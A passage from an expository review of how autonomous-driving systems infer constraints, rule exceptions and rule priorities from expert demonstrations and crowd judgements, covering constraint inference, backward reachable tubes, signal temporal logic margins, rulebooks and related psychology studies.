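Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe, even if the demonstrators were poor at their own tasks. They also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because any policy outside this one violates some possible constraint that all the demonstrators satisfy. The loss from staying within the set disappears with enough demonstrations if the demonstrators are close to optimal, their rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and future tasks resemble theirs.

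These proofs depend on the choice of features. If drivers spent a few seconds over the line while passing lorries on straight roads, and no feature represents visibility, CoCoRL would also permit the car to spend a few seconds over the line on a blind bend.

In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then used them to find a policy for driving straight on. The policies from their method, CoCoRL, were always safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also performed well. When the safe set was small, the optimiser occasionally failed to find a policy in it, and the car stood still before the junction instead. Policies from ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

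The IRL policies did even worse when the task changed, probably because their penalties were then the wrong size. In the toll road example, the price has to be 0.90 to keep a driver who values the road at 2 down to 75% of trips, and 1.90 for a driver who values it at 3. Lindner and colleagues prove that sometimes no single penalty can explain two experts who obey the same constraint, even if the learner knows both experts' rewards.

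Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method can go beyond what the experts did, but only because engineers give it the rewards and a reasonable set of possible constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) seeks a compromise for known rewards, with an algorithm that weighs caution against trajectories that earn much more reward but may include unsafe steps.

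A collection of recordings can also mix experts with different preferences. If some drivers take a coastal road for the view, a learner that assumes everyone is in a hurry may conclude that the motorway is closed. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort unlabelled recordings into groups, infer a reward function for each group, and add prohibitions that make the whole collection more likely. They repeat these steps because each affects the others.

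In their test, some simulated walkers preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and none could enter water. From ten trips by each kind of walker, the learner identified both preferences and inferred that water was prohibited, but it also inferred that some dry squares no walker had visited were prohibited. On a small grid, its error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method.

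Separating the groups probably accounts for less than half of this improvement. Over 50 sets of recordings, the average error was 0.027 when the learner assumed one group and 0.023 when it assumed two. Engineers must also choose the number of groups in advance, and the method still rejects any ban that even one trip breaks.

### States from which failure is inevitable

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a fallen tree and has no room to swerve, it will hit the tree. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable a backward reachable tube. The tube includes the failures themselves, and its size depends on what the vehicle can do. A loaded van that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from the same speed, so its tube is larger.

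Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint inference recovers this tube, although researchers had commonly assumed it recovers the failures. An expert who never hits the tree never enters the tube either, because entering it would lead to a collision. The rules "never hit the tree" and "never enter the tube" therefore allow the same behaviour, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them.

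The main proof considers an ideal learner and an expert with an entropy bonus. Without a constraint, the learner's policy visits every state some of the time. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. A classifier trained to tell the learner's states from the expert's will therefore assign an infinite cost to exactly the states in the tube.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with imperfect learners by simulating two cars steering round a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and direction sharply, and the other could not. They applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to about 200 journeys by each car. The constraint inferred for each car resembled the tube they had computed directly from that car's dynamics. The sluggish car's constraint was larger. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies had mostly used agile systems,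 which helps explain why their learners seemed to have found the actual obstacles.

The result lets engineers estimate a tube from safe recordings without knowing what counts as failure. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies multi-task constraint inference in this way to train functions that a controller can use to stay out of danger.

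It also makes the inferred constraint harder to reuse in another vehicle. Ng and Russell valued reward functions because they transfer to new dynamics, but a tube depends on the dynamics of the original vehicle. A car given the van's constraint will stay 40 metres from the tree when 25 would be enough.

Applying the car's constraint to the van takes more care. If the planner has a model of the van's braking, it can calculate that the van must start slowing down 40 metres away to stay out of the car's tube. But if engineers use the constraint only to check the van's present state, the van will pass the check at 20 metres per second and 30 metres away, when it can no longer stop in time.

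Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, inferring a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The van's constraint rules out being 30 metres from the tree at that speed, but the car's does not, so the combined constraint allows it. If the vehicles vary enough, the states still forbidden should be close to the collision itself. A planner would then have to work out the safe distance for each new vehicle.

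## When the expert breaks a rule on purpose and stays safe

In a deliberate safe violation, an expert knowingly breaks a stated rule without causing harm or serious danger. For example, a driver might safely cross a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle where the law forbids it. A learner that treats the rule as a hard constraint has to discard the rule after seeing this, and one that allows for noise may treat the crossing as a random error. Neither accounts for the possibility that the driver may have had a good reason to cross.

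Apparent violations are common in recorded traffic. Esterle and colleagues checked their formalised German traffic rules against recordings and found that drivers broke them to varying extents. They had not yet established how many of these violations were false alarms, which can occur when a formula is stricter than the law it represents.

### Five readings of one crossing

If a driver crosses a solid line to get around a blocked lane, there may be no rule about solid lines, or there may be a rule with an exception for blocked lanes. The rule may be soft, with a penalty smaller than the penalty for waiting. It may be strict, and the driver made a mistake. Or the driver may have broken it for convenience and would not want anyone to copy the crossing.

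The table shows what each reading predicts in four situations, assuming that drivers always try to avoid collisions.

| Reading | Clear road, nothing to pass | Stopped lorry, oncoming traffic | Slow cyclist, empty oncoming lane | Bus about to move off, empty oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Crosses whenever it helps, for example to cut a bend | Waits | Passes | Passes if that is quicker |
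| Exception for blocked lanes | Stays in lane | Waits | Stays behind, unless the exception covers cyclists | Passes only if the bus counts as blocking the lane |
| Soft rule | Stays in lane unless crossing gains a lot | Waits | Passes if the delay is bad enough | Waits |
| Strict rule, driver erred | Stays in lane, apart from rare slips | Waits, apart from rare slips | Stays behind, apart from rare slips | Waits, apart from rare slips |
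| Broken for convenience | Driver stays in lane unless crossing gains a lot; learner should always stay | Both wait | Driver passes if in a hurry; learner should stay behind | Both wait |

Oncoming traffic helps to rule out accidental crossings, though it hardly separates the readings. A driver who drifts over the line does not check the road first. If the oncoming lane is clear 30% of the time, about 30% of accidental crossings will happen in a gap, compared with nearly all deliberate ones. Five crossings that all happen in gaps therefore favour deliberate crossing by about 400 to 1. They are not evidence against other mistakes, such as misremembering the law, because a driver who wrongly believes that crossing is legal also waits for a gap.

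How a driver treats cyclists is more informative than how they treat lorries. A driver who passes lorries but stays behind cyclists probably follows a rule with an exception, while one who passes both probably recognises no rule or a soft one.

No recording can show whether a rule is soft or was broken for convenience, because the driver behaves identically in both cases. The cases differ in what the driver wants the learner to do, as with the driving instructor in the first section.

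### When circumstances explain an odd act

A broken-down lorry gives a driver a reason to cross the line. Suppose a driver who recognises no rule against crossing does so on half of all open bends, and a driver who follows the rule except when the lane is blocked does so on 1% of them. One crossing on an open bend then favours "no rule" by 50 to 1. Both drivers nearly always cross when stuck behind a broken-down lorry, so a crossing there barely changes the odds between them.

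Psychologists have looked for this kind of inference in infants. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with her hands free tried using their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

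Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants imitate rationally. If an adult uses her head instead of her hands when her hands are free, she must have some reason, so the method may be worth copying. If she is using her hands to hold a blanket, that explains her choice, and infants whose hands are free don't need to copy it.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They first reproduced the original result: 10 of 14 infants copied the adult with free hands, and 4 of 14 copied the adult holding the blanket. They then let another group get used to the blanket during a five-minute warm-up. The adult's hands were just as occupied, but 11 of these 15 infants copied her. If infants were reasoning about her circumstances, few should have done so. In a fourth group, the adult's hands were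 free but red smileys were on the table, and 8 of 15 infants copied her. This was a smaller share than with free hands alone, as expected if distraction reduces copying, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Paulus and colleagues offered a third explanation. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean towards the lamp, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that the results behind this account have other explanations.

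Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference in copying between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. Half the children copied the action in the laboratory, and 42% at home or in day care. The adults did not pretend to be cold, which may have made it harder for the children to see why the adults' hands were covered. Other groups have reproduced the original difference, so it seems to be real under some conditions, but it may not come from children reasoning about the adult's situation.

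Engineers face the same difficulty when they want to know whether a car treats a lorry as a reason to cross, because the car may only have learned to associate lorries with crossing. The engineers could test this by parking a lorry beside the road, where it looks the same but blocks nothing.

### What a crossing and a wait reveal about the penalty

If the rule is soft, the driver's choices put limits on its penalty. Suppose overtaking takes 1 unit of effort, and crossing the line adds an unknown penalty w. The driver crosses to avoid a wait as bad as 20 units of effort, so 1 + w must be less than 20. On another day, the same driver sits out a wait as bad as 3 units, so 1 + w must be more than 3. So w lies between 2 and 19.

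A wait costing 11 would be the most useful next observation. If the driver crosses, w is below 10, and if the driver waits, w is above 10. On real roads, however, the learner can't choose the delays.

These limits assume that the driver always picks the better option. With a rationality parameter β of 1, a driver whose penalty is 1 would still accept the shorter wait 27% of the time, so the learner cannot rule that penalty out. A penalty of 25 is much less plausible, because the driver would then cross to avoid the longer wait only about once in 400 times.

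The learner also has to know how much the driver minds waiting. If this driver were late for work and minded each wait twice as much, the same choices would mean w is between 5 and 39.

A rule with an exception can explain the same two choices without a penalty. Suppose the longer wait was behind a broken-down lorry and the shorter one was behind a bus at a stop. A rule with an exception for broken-down vehicles would allow the driver to pass the lorry but not the bus.

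The two explanations predict different behaviour behind a cyclist who would cause a delay with a penalty of 20. A driver with the soft rule passes, because the penalty for crossing is lower than that. A driver whose exception covers only broken-down vehicles stays behind, even if the penalty for the delay is 500. The predictions also differ behind a broken-down lorry that a recovery truck is about to tow away. If the penalty for the remaining wait is 2, the driver with the exception crosses, because the penalty for overtaking is only 1. The driver with the soft rule waits, because the penalty for crossing is more than 3.

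An exception can also depend on the delay itself. A rule that allows crossing only when the wait would cost more than 10 produces the same crossings as a penalty of 9. More recordings could not distinguish the two, and a car would behave the same under either.

### Exceptions written into the rule

The centreline formula in the first section put the exception in the premise. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, add exceptions to the conclusion instead, using the connective ∨ ("or"). Their main example is a car at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. In simplified form, the rule is

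G((*junction* ∧ *red*) → ((*behind line* ∧ *stopped*) ∨ (*emergency vehicle behind* ∧ *crosses line*))).

The car must either stop behind the stop line or cross it to let an emergency vehicle through. The same pattern for the centreline gives

G(*solid* → (¬*cross* ∨ (*obstruction* ∧ *clear*))).

This is logically equivalent to the earlier formula, so the choice between the two is a matter of convenience.

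An "or" in a rule permits an action without requiring it. In one of their tests, Manas and Paschke changed a recorded scenario so that the car stayed behind the stop line and blocked the emergency vehicle. They call this a violation because drivers must make way. But the car still satisfies the formula as printed, since stopping behind the line is one of the two options. Engineers would need a separate rule to require the car to move. The rule for the driver behind the lorry is probably meant only to give permission.

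*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a centreline rule with two layers, a base rule that forbids crossing a solid line and an exception that allows a driver to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A monitor that has both layers can record a crossing as justified instead of just flagging it. Engineers must first define "with caution" in measurable terms, such as a minimum gap to the nearest oncoming car.

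Another option is defeasible deontic logic, which a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) recommends for handling exceptions and vague terms in traffic rules. Deontic logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means a rule holds by default unless a stronger one overrides it. Engineers could write the prohibition on crossing and the permission to pass a stalled vehicle as separate rules, then specify that the permission overrides the prohibition. They could add more exceptions without rewriting the prohibition.

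People wrote all of these exceptions by hand. A learner could use them as candidate explanations for a crossing, but it may not see enough crossings to choose between them. Manas and Paschke had difficulty finding rule violations in most public driving datasets, so they edited vehicle positions by hand to create some of their test cases.

### Learning how far each rule may bend

A learner can also infer from experts how much it may relax each rule in each situation. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cho and Oh, 2018) applies this approach to driving dilemmas, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to pass an illegally parked vehicle.

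Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to continuously varying measurements, such as position and speed. Besides true or false, it gives each rule a number, called the robustness degree, for how much the car satisfies or breaks the rule. For "stay in your lane", the number could be 0.4 when the car is 0.4 metres inside the lane's limit and −1.2 when it is 1.2 metres beyond it. If a rule must hold throughout a period, its robustness is the lowest value during that period.

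Cho and Oh then require the robustness of each rule to stay above a margin r, which they call the robustness slackness. When r is 0, the car must obey the rule. A positive r makes the car keep some distance from breaking it, and a negative r allows a limited violation. If r is −1.5 for the lane rule, the car in the example could go up to 1.5 metres over.

To learn the margins, they go through the demonstrations step by step. At each moment, they record the lowest robustness that the expert reaches over the next few steps, together with features of the situation, such as the distances to other cars. Gaussian-process regression then predicts the margin for a new situation:

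predicted margin = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹d.

Here d lists the recorded margins, k measures how similar the new situation is to each recorded one, K holds the similarities among the recorded situations, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the recordings. The recordings most similar to the new situation generally influence the prediction most. The method also calculates each prediction's uncertainty, which is high when no recorded situation resembles the new one.

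The car uses these margins in model predictive control. At every step, it plans the best sequence of controls for a short time ahead, subject to the margin for each rule. It then carries out the first control and plans again. If the uncertainty about a margin is too high, the controller sets the margin to 0, so the car obeys the written rule in unfamiliar situations. This default is cautious, but it could leave the car stuck behind a kind of obstruction that no expert had passed.

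In the main simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and another car approaches from the opposite direction. The five rules are to stay in lane, avoid the other car, avoid the obstacle, keep to the speed limit and stay on the track. When the other car is close, the learned margin for the lane rule is positive in the area before the obstacle, so the car has to stay on its side. When the other car is still far away or has already passed, the margin is negative and the car may cross the double yellow line. The margin for the speed rule changes in a similar way, so the car slows down in front of the obstacle and speeds up when the way is clear.

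Cho and Oh compared their controller with one that enforced every rule strictly and with a behavioural clone. They report that their controller drove more like the human expert than the strict one did. The clone chose controls similar to their controller's in most cases, but hit the obstacle in one example. The comparison consists of plotted trajectories without failure rates, so it shows that cloning can fail but not how often.

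The designers' own controller avoided the obstacle partly because they did not let it learn that rule freely. They set the lowest permitted margin for the obstacle rule to 0, so that no prediction could allow a collision, and let the demonstrations determine how far the controller could break the other rules. Without that limit, a small regression error could be dangerous. If experts pass 0.2 metres from an obstacle and the prediction is 0.3 metres too low, the margin becomes −0.1 and the car may hit the obstacle.

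The margins also don't show why the experts crossed. An exception for blocked lanes, a soft rule and a habit of breaking rules for convenience could all produce the same recordings, and so the same margins. Cho and Oh assume that their experts know which rules should come first and how well to satisfy each one, which excludes mistakes and bad habits. In a second simulation, based on a Los Angeles highway, the car broke the speed limit and a rule about slowing down behind other vehicles. Cho and Oh could only suggest a likely reason, which was that a fast car was approaching from behind.

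### Inferring a penalty or an allowance

A learner can estimate the penalty for crossing from many drivers if it already knows the rewards for everything else. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, adapt maximum causal entropy IRL for this. They write the reward that guides the expert as

R − P,

where R is the known reward for the task and P is an unknown penalty that depends on features such as being over a solid line. The learner predicts how often experts would show each feature under its current estimate of P. If the prediction is higher than the recorded frequency, it raises the penalty for that feature, and if the prediction is lower, it reduces the penalty.

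Suppose crossing is better than waiting by 4 units when there is no penalty. With β at 1, the model predicts that drivers will cross 98% of the time. If they actually cross 27% of the time, a penalty of 5 makes the prediction match. But the frequency would also be about 27% if 27 drivers in 100 ignored the line and the other 73 never crossed it, in which case a penalty of 5 would not describe any of the drivers.

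Glazier and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids of 81 squares. Each straight move lost 4 points, reaching the goal earned 10, and breaking a constraint lost 50. One action in ten failed and led to a random move. With a suitable threshold for counting errors, the learner almost never inferred constraints that did not exist, even from a few demonstrations. In another test, penalties learned on one grid helped the learner learn faster and earn more reward on a grid with a different layout.

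A penalty of 50 outweighs twelve straight moves, so the simulated experts probably took a detour whenever they could and broke constraints mainly when an action failed. The tests therefore provide little evidence about drivers who weigh up a rule and decide to break it. A penalty closer to that of a detour would have tested that case better.

Engineers can turn the penalties back into bans by setting a threshold. Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that something is forbidden, using

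1 / (1 + exp(−(P − σ)/σ)),

where σ measures how much the rewards vary. On a grid with hard constraints, the best results came from treating anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as a ban, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. A slightly higher threshold could turn the same inferred ban into a price that a car may choose to pay.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" in a different sense. Its constraints limit an average over many trips, so a single trip may exceed the limit. If the limit is an average of 2 seconds per trip over solid lines, a driver can meet it by spending 10 seconds over them on one trip in five and none on the others.

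As in the toll road example, an allowance and a penalty can explain the same driving but lead to different behaviour later. If roadworks double the number of blocked lanes, a driver who incurs a fixed penalty for each crossing will still pass every obstruction, while one with an allowance of 2 seconds will have to wait behind half of them.

Gaurav and colleagues' method alternates between finding a policy and adjusting the constraint, much like the two-player game in the previous section. They prove that an idealised version arrives at the expert's behaviour, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. The practical version has no such guarantee, but in four simple simulations it recovered the constraints with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.25 for the better of two competing methods in each simulation.

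Gaurav and colleagues warn that if the experts are not optimal, their method may infer the wrong constraints, ones that make the recorded behaviour optimal. They did not test this, but it would be the same error as inferring a ban because a driver failed to notice a gap. If a nervous driver waits at a penalty of 20 when a legal crossing would carry a penalty of 1, the learner has to infer a prohibition that doesn't exist to explain the 19-unit difference.

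Mistakes in the other direction could produce an allowance that nobody intended. Suppose a driver follows the strict rule but drifts over the line for an average of 2 seconds per trip. If the constraint can depend only on time spent over the line, the learner has to permit those 2 seconds. A car that maximises reward will use them to overtake, which the driver never did.

### Why people would want a car to cross

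Whether a learner should copy a driver who crosses a solid line depends on the reasons for crossing, which people can state. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The specialists watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line. The cyclist is going half as fast as the car, the oncoming lane is empty, and the passenger is on the way to an important meeting.

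The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Some specialists also volunteered what the car should do. Those who expected it to stay behind the cyclist mostly said that engineers program such cars to obey the law, or that overtaking would be risky. Many of those who expected it to overtake thought the passenger would take control, often to avoid being late. One pointed out that British law would allow overtaking if the cyclist was slow enough.

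Only one specialist, who worked on the legal side of automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the line, arguing that a car stuck behind a cyclist holds up traffic, makes the cyclist uncomfortable and may lead frustrated drivers to take risks. The participants were not asked directly what the car should do, so their answers should not be counted as votes. They were also judging an automated car in a video, so their reasons may differ from those drivers have for crossing the line themselves.

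In the answers, being late often explained why someone would cross, while traffic flow and other people's safety more often explained why the car should. A driver could cross at the same moment and in the same way for either reason, so a learner that copied the crossing could be following either a reason the specialists endorsed or perhaps only one person's hurry.

Safety came first in nearly all the answers, but specialists used it to justify both choices. Some expected the car to stay behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others wanted it to pass so that it would not disrupt traffic. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should obey the law by default and break it only when doing so is safe and obeying would defeat more important aims.

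Specialists who approved of one violation did not necessarily approve of others. One of them wanted the car to pass the cyclist but thought that automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts, even where human drivers routinely ignore it. Recordings of both situations would show drivers breaking a rule without causing a crash, so a learner would need other information to infer that this specialist wanted it to copy only the drivers who passed the cyclist.

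## Learning which rules take priority over others

An expert who wants an automated car to cross a double yellow line to avoid holding up traffic is putting one rule above another. Engineers could add this as an exception to the rule about the line, but they would need more exceptions for every other conflict between rules. They could instead rank the rules and use the ranking to settle conflicts. A learner would then have to infer the ranking, either from what experts do or from what people prefer when they watch others drive.

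### How a rulebook ranks behaviour

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) used such a ranking for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies and increases with the severity of the violation.

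The choice of score affects what a car does once it has to break a rule. If any speeding scores 1 and no speeding scores 0, a car that has to speed for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, so that the car speeds only briefly.

The order can be partial, so engineers may leave some rules unranked against each other. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x does.

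One of their examples can be adapted to the driver behind the broken-down lorry. The driver can wait, cross the line with a clear view, or squeeze past within the lane. Suppose none of these causes a collision, and the rules are to keep moving, stay on the correct side of the line, and stay at least 1 metre from other vehicles.

| Option | Seconds stuck | Seconds over the line | Metres short of the 1-metre gap |
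|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross with a clear view | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If engineers rank "keep moving" above the other two rules and leave those two unranked, crossing the line and squeezing past are both better than waiting. Neither is better than the other, because crossing is worse for the line rule and squeezing is worse for the clearance rule. If engineers then rank clearance above the line rule, the driver should cross, and if they rank it below, the driver should squeeze past. Waiting is best only if "keep moving" ranks below both.

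Crossing the line, squeezing past, and waiting each violate exactly one rule, so under a complete ranking of the rules, the best option is the one that violates the lowest-ranked rule. A learner that sees the driver cross can infer that the line rule ranks below the other two, but not how those two compare. To learn that, it has to watch the driver when oncoming traffic prevents crossing. Squeezing past then shows that the driver ranks moving above clearance, and waiting shows the reverse.

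### Strict priority and weighted sums

This inference assumes that the driver follows a strict order, in which a lower-ranked rule matters only when the options tie on every rule above it. Minimum-violation planning searches for the best behaviour under such an order. Reyes Castro and colleagues used it for the car that leaves the right lane when that lane is blocked.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to realistic vehicle dynamics. Its controller satisfies every rule if it can. Otherwise, it relaxes the rules step by step according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. The paper also uses the controller to judge finished drives, and rejects a drive if the controller can find another that violates the rules less, given their priorities. If "keep moving" outranks the line rule, a driver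 who crosses the line to get around the lorry would pass this test, but one who stays over it for longer than necessary would fail.

The reward functions in earlier sections add up weighted penalties instead. Suppose a driver loses 100 points for each metre short of the 1-metre gap and 1 point for each second over the line. Squeezing past the lorry then loses 40 points and crossing the line loses 6, so the driver crosses. A strict order that ranks clearance above the line rule would require the same choice.

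The two models give different answers for another lorry, which leaves a gap of 98 centimetres and takes 20 seconds to pass on the other side of the road. Squeezing past now loses 2 points and crossing loses 20, so squeezing past has the better weighted sum. The strict order still requires crossing, which means spending 20 seconds on the wrong side of the road to gain 2 centimetres of clearance. Raising the clearance penalty to 10,000 points per metre would give crossing the better weighted sum here, but the models would still give different answers for a gap that was only a millimetre too small.

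Weights can reproduce a strict order of priority if each rule counts only as kept or broken. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, breaking the top rule lowers the score more than breaking both of the others. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works for any number of rules if the weights grow fast enough. The paper's planner can therefore avoid checking every combination of kept and broken rules (16,384 for 14 rules) and update its plan seven to ten times a second.

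An observer who sees only one manoeuvre can easily mistake a trade-off for a strict order. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and say it prioritised passenger comfort over staying on the correct side. If that order were strict, the car would change sides for even the slightest gain in comfort. A car using a weighted sum could also change sides to avoid a large puddle, but would stay in its lane for a small one.

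### Testing a rulebook against a crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared an expert-written rulebook with the judgements of ordinary drivers. The researchers simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed 65 online annotators videos of two drives through the same scenario and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive. The annotators had all driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

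The researchers scored every drive on 14 rules. The average drive broke four of them, and only about 4% of drives broke none. These figures don't show that ordinary drivers break rules this often, because the researchers chose scenarios that brought rules into conflict and counted even legal lane changes as violations of their "stay in lane" rule.

Experts ranked the 14 rules without seeing the judgements. They put collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top, followed by collisions with vehicles. The resulting rulebook could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had left clearance on the left and clearance on the right unranked. On the pairs it could compare, it matched the crowd's consensus 78.9% of the time. The median for individual annotators was 84.1%, which is probably a little high because their own votes helped form the consensus.

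Disagreement among annotators explains some of the mismatches. When Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree to fill in the missing comparisons, accuracy was 57% on pairs where annotators were almost evenly split and 87% on pairs where more than 90% of them agreed. But in the remaining 13% of these high-agreement pairs, nearly all the annotators disagreed with the experts' order.

In one pair of drives, keeping a safe distance conflicts with staying on the correct side of the road. In the first drive, the car comes much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked "drive on the correct side of the road" above clearance on the right, so the first drive ranks higher under the rulebook, but none of the 14 annotators who saw the pair chose it.

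Swapping the two rules would fix this pair, but the car would then have to drive far into the oncoming lane to avoid being slightly too close to a vehicle on its right. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that are below a threshold learned from data. The threshold has to apply to each violation separately. If it applied to the difference between two drives, the ranking could be circular. Suppose drives A, B and C are 0, 20 and 40 centimetres over the line, and 60, 30 and 0 centimetres short of the required clearance. If differences under 30 centimetres don't count for the line rule, B ranks above A and C above B on clearance, but A ranks above C on the line rule.

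Weights learned from the judgements can correctly rank the pair that the rulebook gets wrong, but they can also misrank pairs that the rulebook gets right. In one such pair, the car hits a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranks hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of 34 annotators. Two models trained on the annotators' judgements, a logistic regression and a random forest, ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, even though the random forest had the higher overall accuracy, at 82.3%.

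Censi and colleagues' proposal would prevent this by having engineers put the safety rules at the top of the rulebook and let data determine other things, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle or the order of less critical rules. Cho and Oh did something similar by keeping their controller's obstacle rule fixed.

### Priorities that change with the situation

Chang and colleagues tested their own rulebook on the same judgements. They formalised 19 rules, sorted them into groups and ranked the groups, because 19 individual rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. They put safety-critical rules first, followed by compliance with the road layout, rules that make traffic safer, predictability and precautions. They left out progress and comfort because they could not test these with the dataset.

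They chose this order without using the crowd's judgements, and it matched the consensus on 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for the experts' rulebook with the decision tree. Fitting the numbers inside the rules, such as the required clearance, to the judgements raised accuracy to 81.8%. Counting a car as being on the wrong side only if its centre had crossed, rather than if any part of it had, reversed the rulebook's ranking of 69 pairs and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

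Chang and colleagues then let the order vary between scenarios. For each of the 92 scenarios, an algorithm kept the safety-critical group at the top and swapped the other groups as long as this improved the match with the crowd. Accuracy rose to 86.0%, or 85.1% when the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context.

This is plausible, but the gain is weak evidence for it. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs. Choosing the best of 24 orders for so few pairs will usually improve the match even if people apply the same priorities everywhere. The gain is about 84 pairs, less than one per scenario. They also don't report testing the chosen orders on judgements the algorithm hadn't used.

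One of their scenarios suggests that annotators may want an exception to a rule rather than a new order. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the original order favours swerving to keep clear of them. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The algorithm matched this preference by ranking predictability above the group that contains the clearance rules. Chang and colleagues note that distinguishing violations caused by the car from those caused by others could also prevent the error. The clearance rule would then have an exception for people who walk up to the car, and the order could stay the same.

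Any priority that changes with the situation can be rewritten as an exception in this way. "Behind a broken-down vehicle, moving outranks the line rule" leads to the same decision to cross as "the line rule does not apply behind a broken-down vehicle". But the two can lead to different behaviour after the driver crosses. An exception suspends the line rule, so the driver has no reason to hurry back into lane. If the rule is only outranked, each extra second over the line still adds to the violation, provided that the rule's score measures time. A learner could therefore look at how long drivers stay over the line after passing the lorry, although they may also return quickly because they fear oncoming traffic.

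Priorities and exceptions also extend differently to new situations. If a single order ranks moving above the line rule, a car can apply it to a fallen tree or a flooded lane, even if no engineer thought of either. If each of 92 scenarios has its own order, the car needs a general description of when each order applies before it can choose one for a new scenario. Chang and colleagues give one such description when they suggest that an ambulance on duty may rank progress above the rules about road layout. This description covers many conflicts, so it is reasonable to call it a change of priorities. Reordering whole groups to correct one judgement about pedestrians looks more like an unwritten exception.

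### When people accept a broken rule

Psychologists have studied how people decide such cases outside driving. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people whether it was acceptable to jump a queue in 25 situations at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, such as when a customer has dropped a soup spoon and wants another, or when a passenger's flight leaves in 20 minutes. Participants answered yes or no, and also rated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. According to a 2022 preprint of the same title, the researchers kept the answers of 301 of the 407 people they recruited.

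*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that people's willingness to let someone go first varied widely between situations. They allowed it in 88% of 86 responses about a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, but in only 5% of responses about someone whose flight left in three hours.

Awad and colleagues considered whether people might be using the ordinary rule with one exception, for anyone who doesn't want the queue's main service. The exception would cover someone replacing a dropped spoon but not someone ordering a sandwich. It failed to explain the answers, because approval also varied among requests for the main service and among requests for other things.

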